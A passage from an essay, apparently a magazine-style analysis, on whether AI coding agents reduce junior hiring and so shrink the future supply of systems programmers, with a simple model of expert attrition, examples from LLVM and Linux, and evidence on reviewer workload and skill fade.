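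The payroll study offers some indirect support for the worry. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working with others. Employers seem to value tacit knowledge more as models supply the codified kind, but beginners have usually acquired tacit knowledge in the jobs that are becoming scarcer. For example, a programmer might learn to keep the unused read in a network driver by once deleting a line like it and having a reviewer explain the damage.

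The loss would be gradual. Suppose an expert needs ten years of training and then works for 25, and equal numbers start each year. If employers hire a fifth fewer beginners for five years and then return to normal, the number of experts will eventually fall by 4 per cent, because one year's intake out of 25 will be missing. If hiring never recovers, the number will eventually fall by a fifth, but that will take 35 years.

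One reply is that many systems experts never depended on junior jobs. Lattner began LLVM and Torvalds began Linux while they were students. A student today can have an agent build a small kernel in an afternoon, ask the agent about every part, and then try to break the kernel. It is uncertain whether people learn as much this way. Someone who debugs a scheduler lockup for a week will probably remember the cause, but an agent may fix the bug before its user understands it.

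Programmers have also entered the profession through open-source projects, and LLVM and Zig limit the use of AI partly to protect this route. Such rules help only if reviewers have time to teach. Wilson cites a study in which senior developers' own output fell by 19 per cent as they reviewed more AI-generated code.

Experts can also lose skills. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience, yet one compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That comment shows reluctance, which doesn't necessarily mean the developer had become less able to work without AI. Wilson notes that skills fade over months, so a study lasting a few weeks would miss the decline.

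Agents may also improve fast enough that the world needs fewer systems experts, in which case hiring fewer beginners now would do little harm. But training too few people is harder to correct than training too many, which would leave some of them having to find other work. If there are too few experts in 2036 and agents still need their supervision, the beginners employers hire that year won't be experts until 2046.
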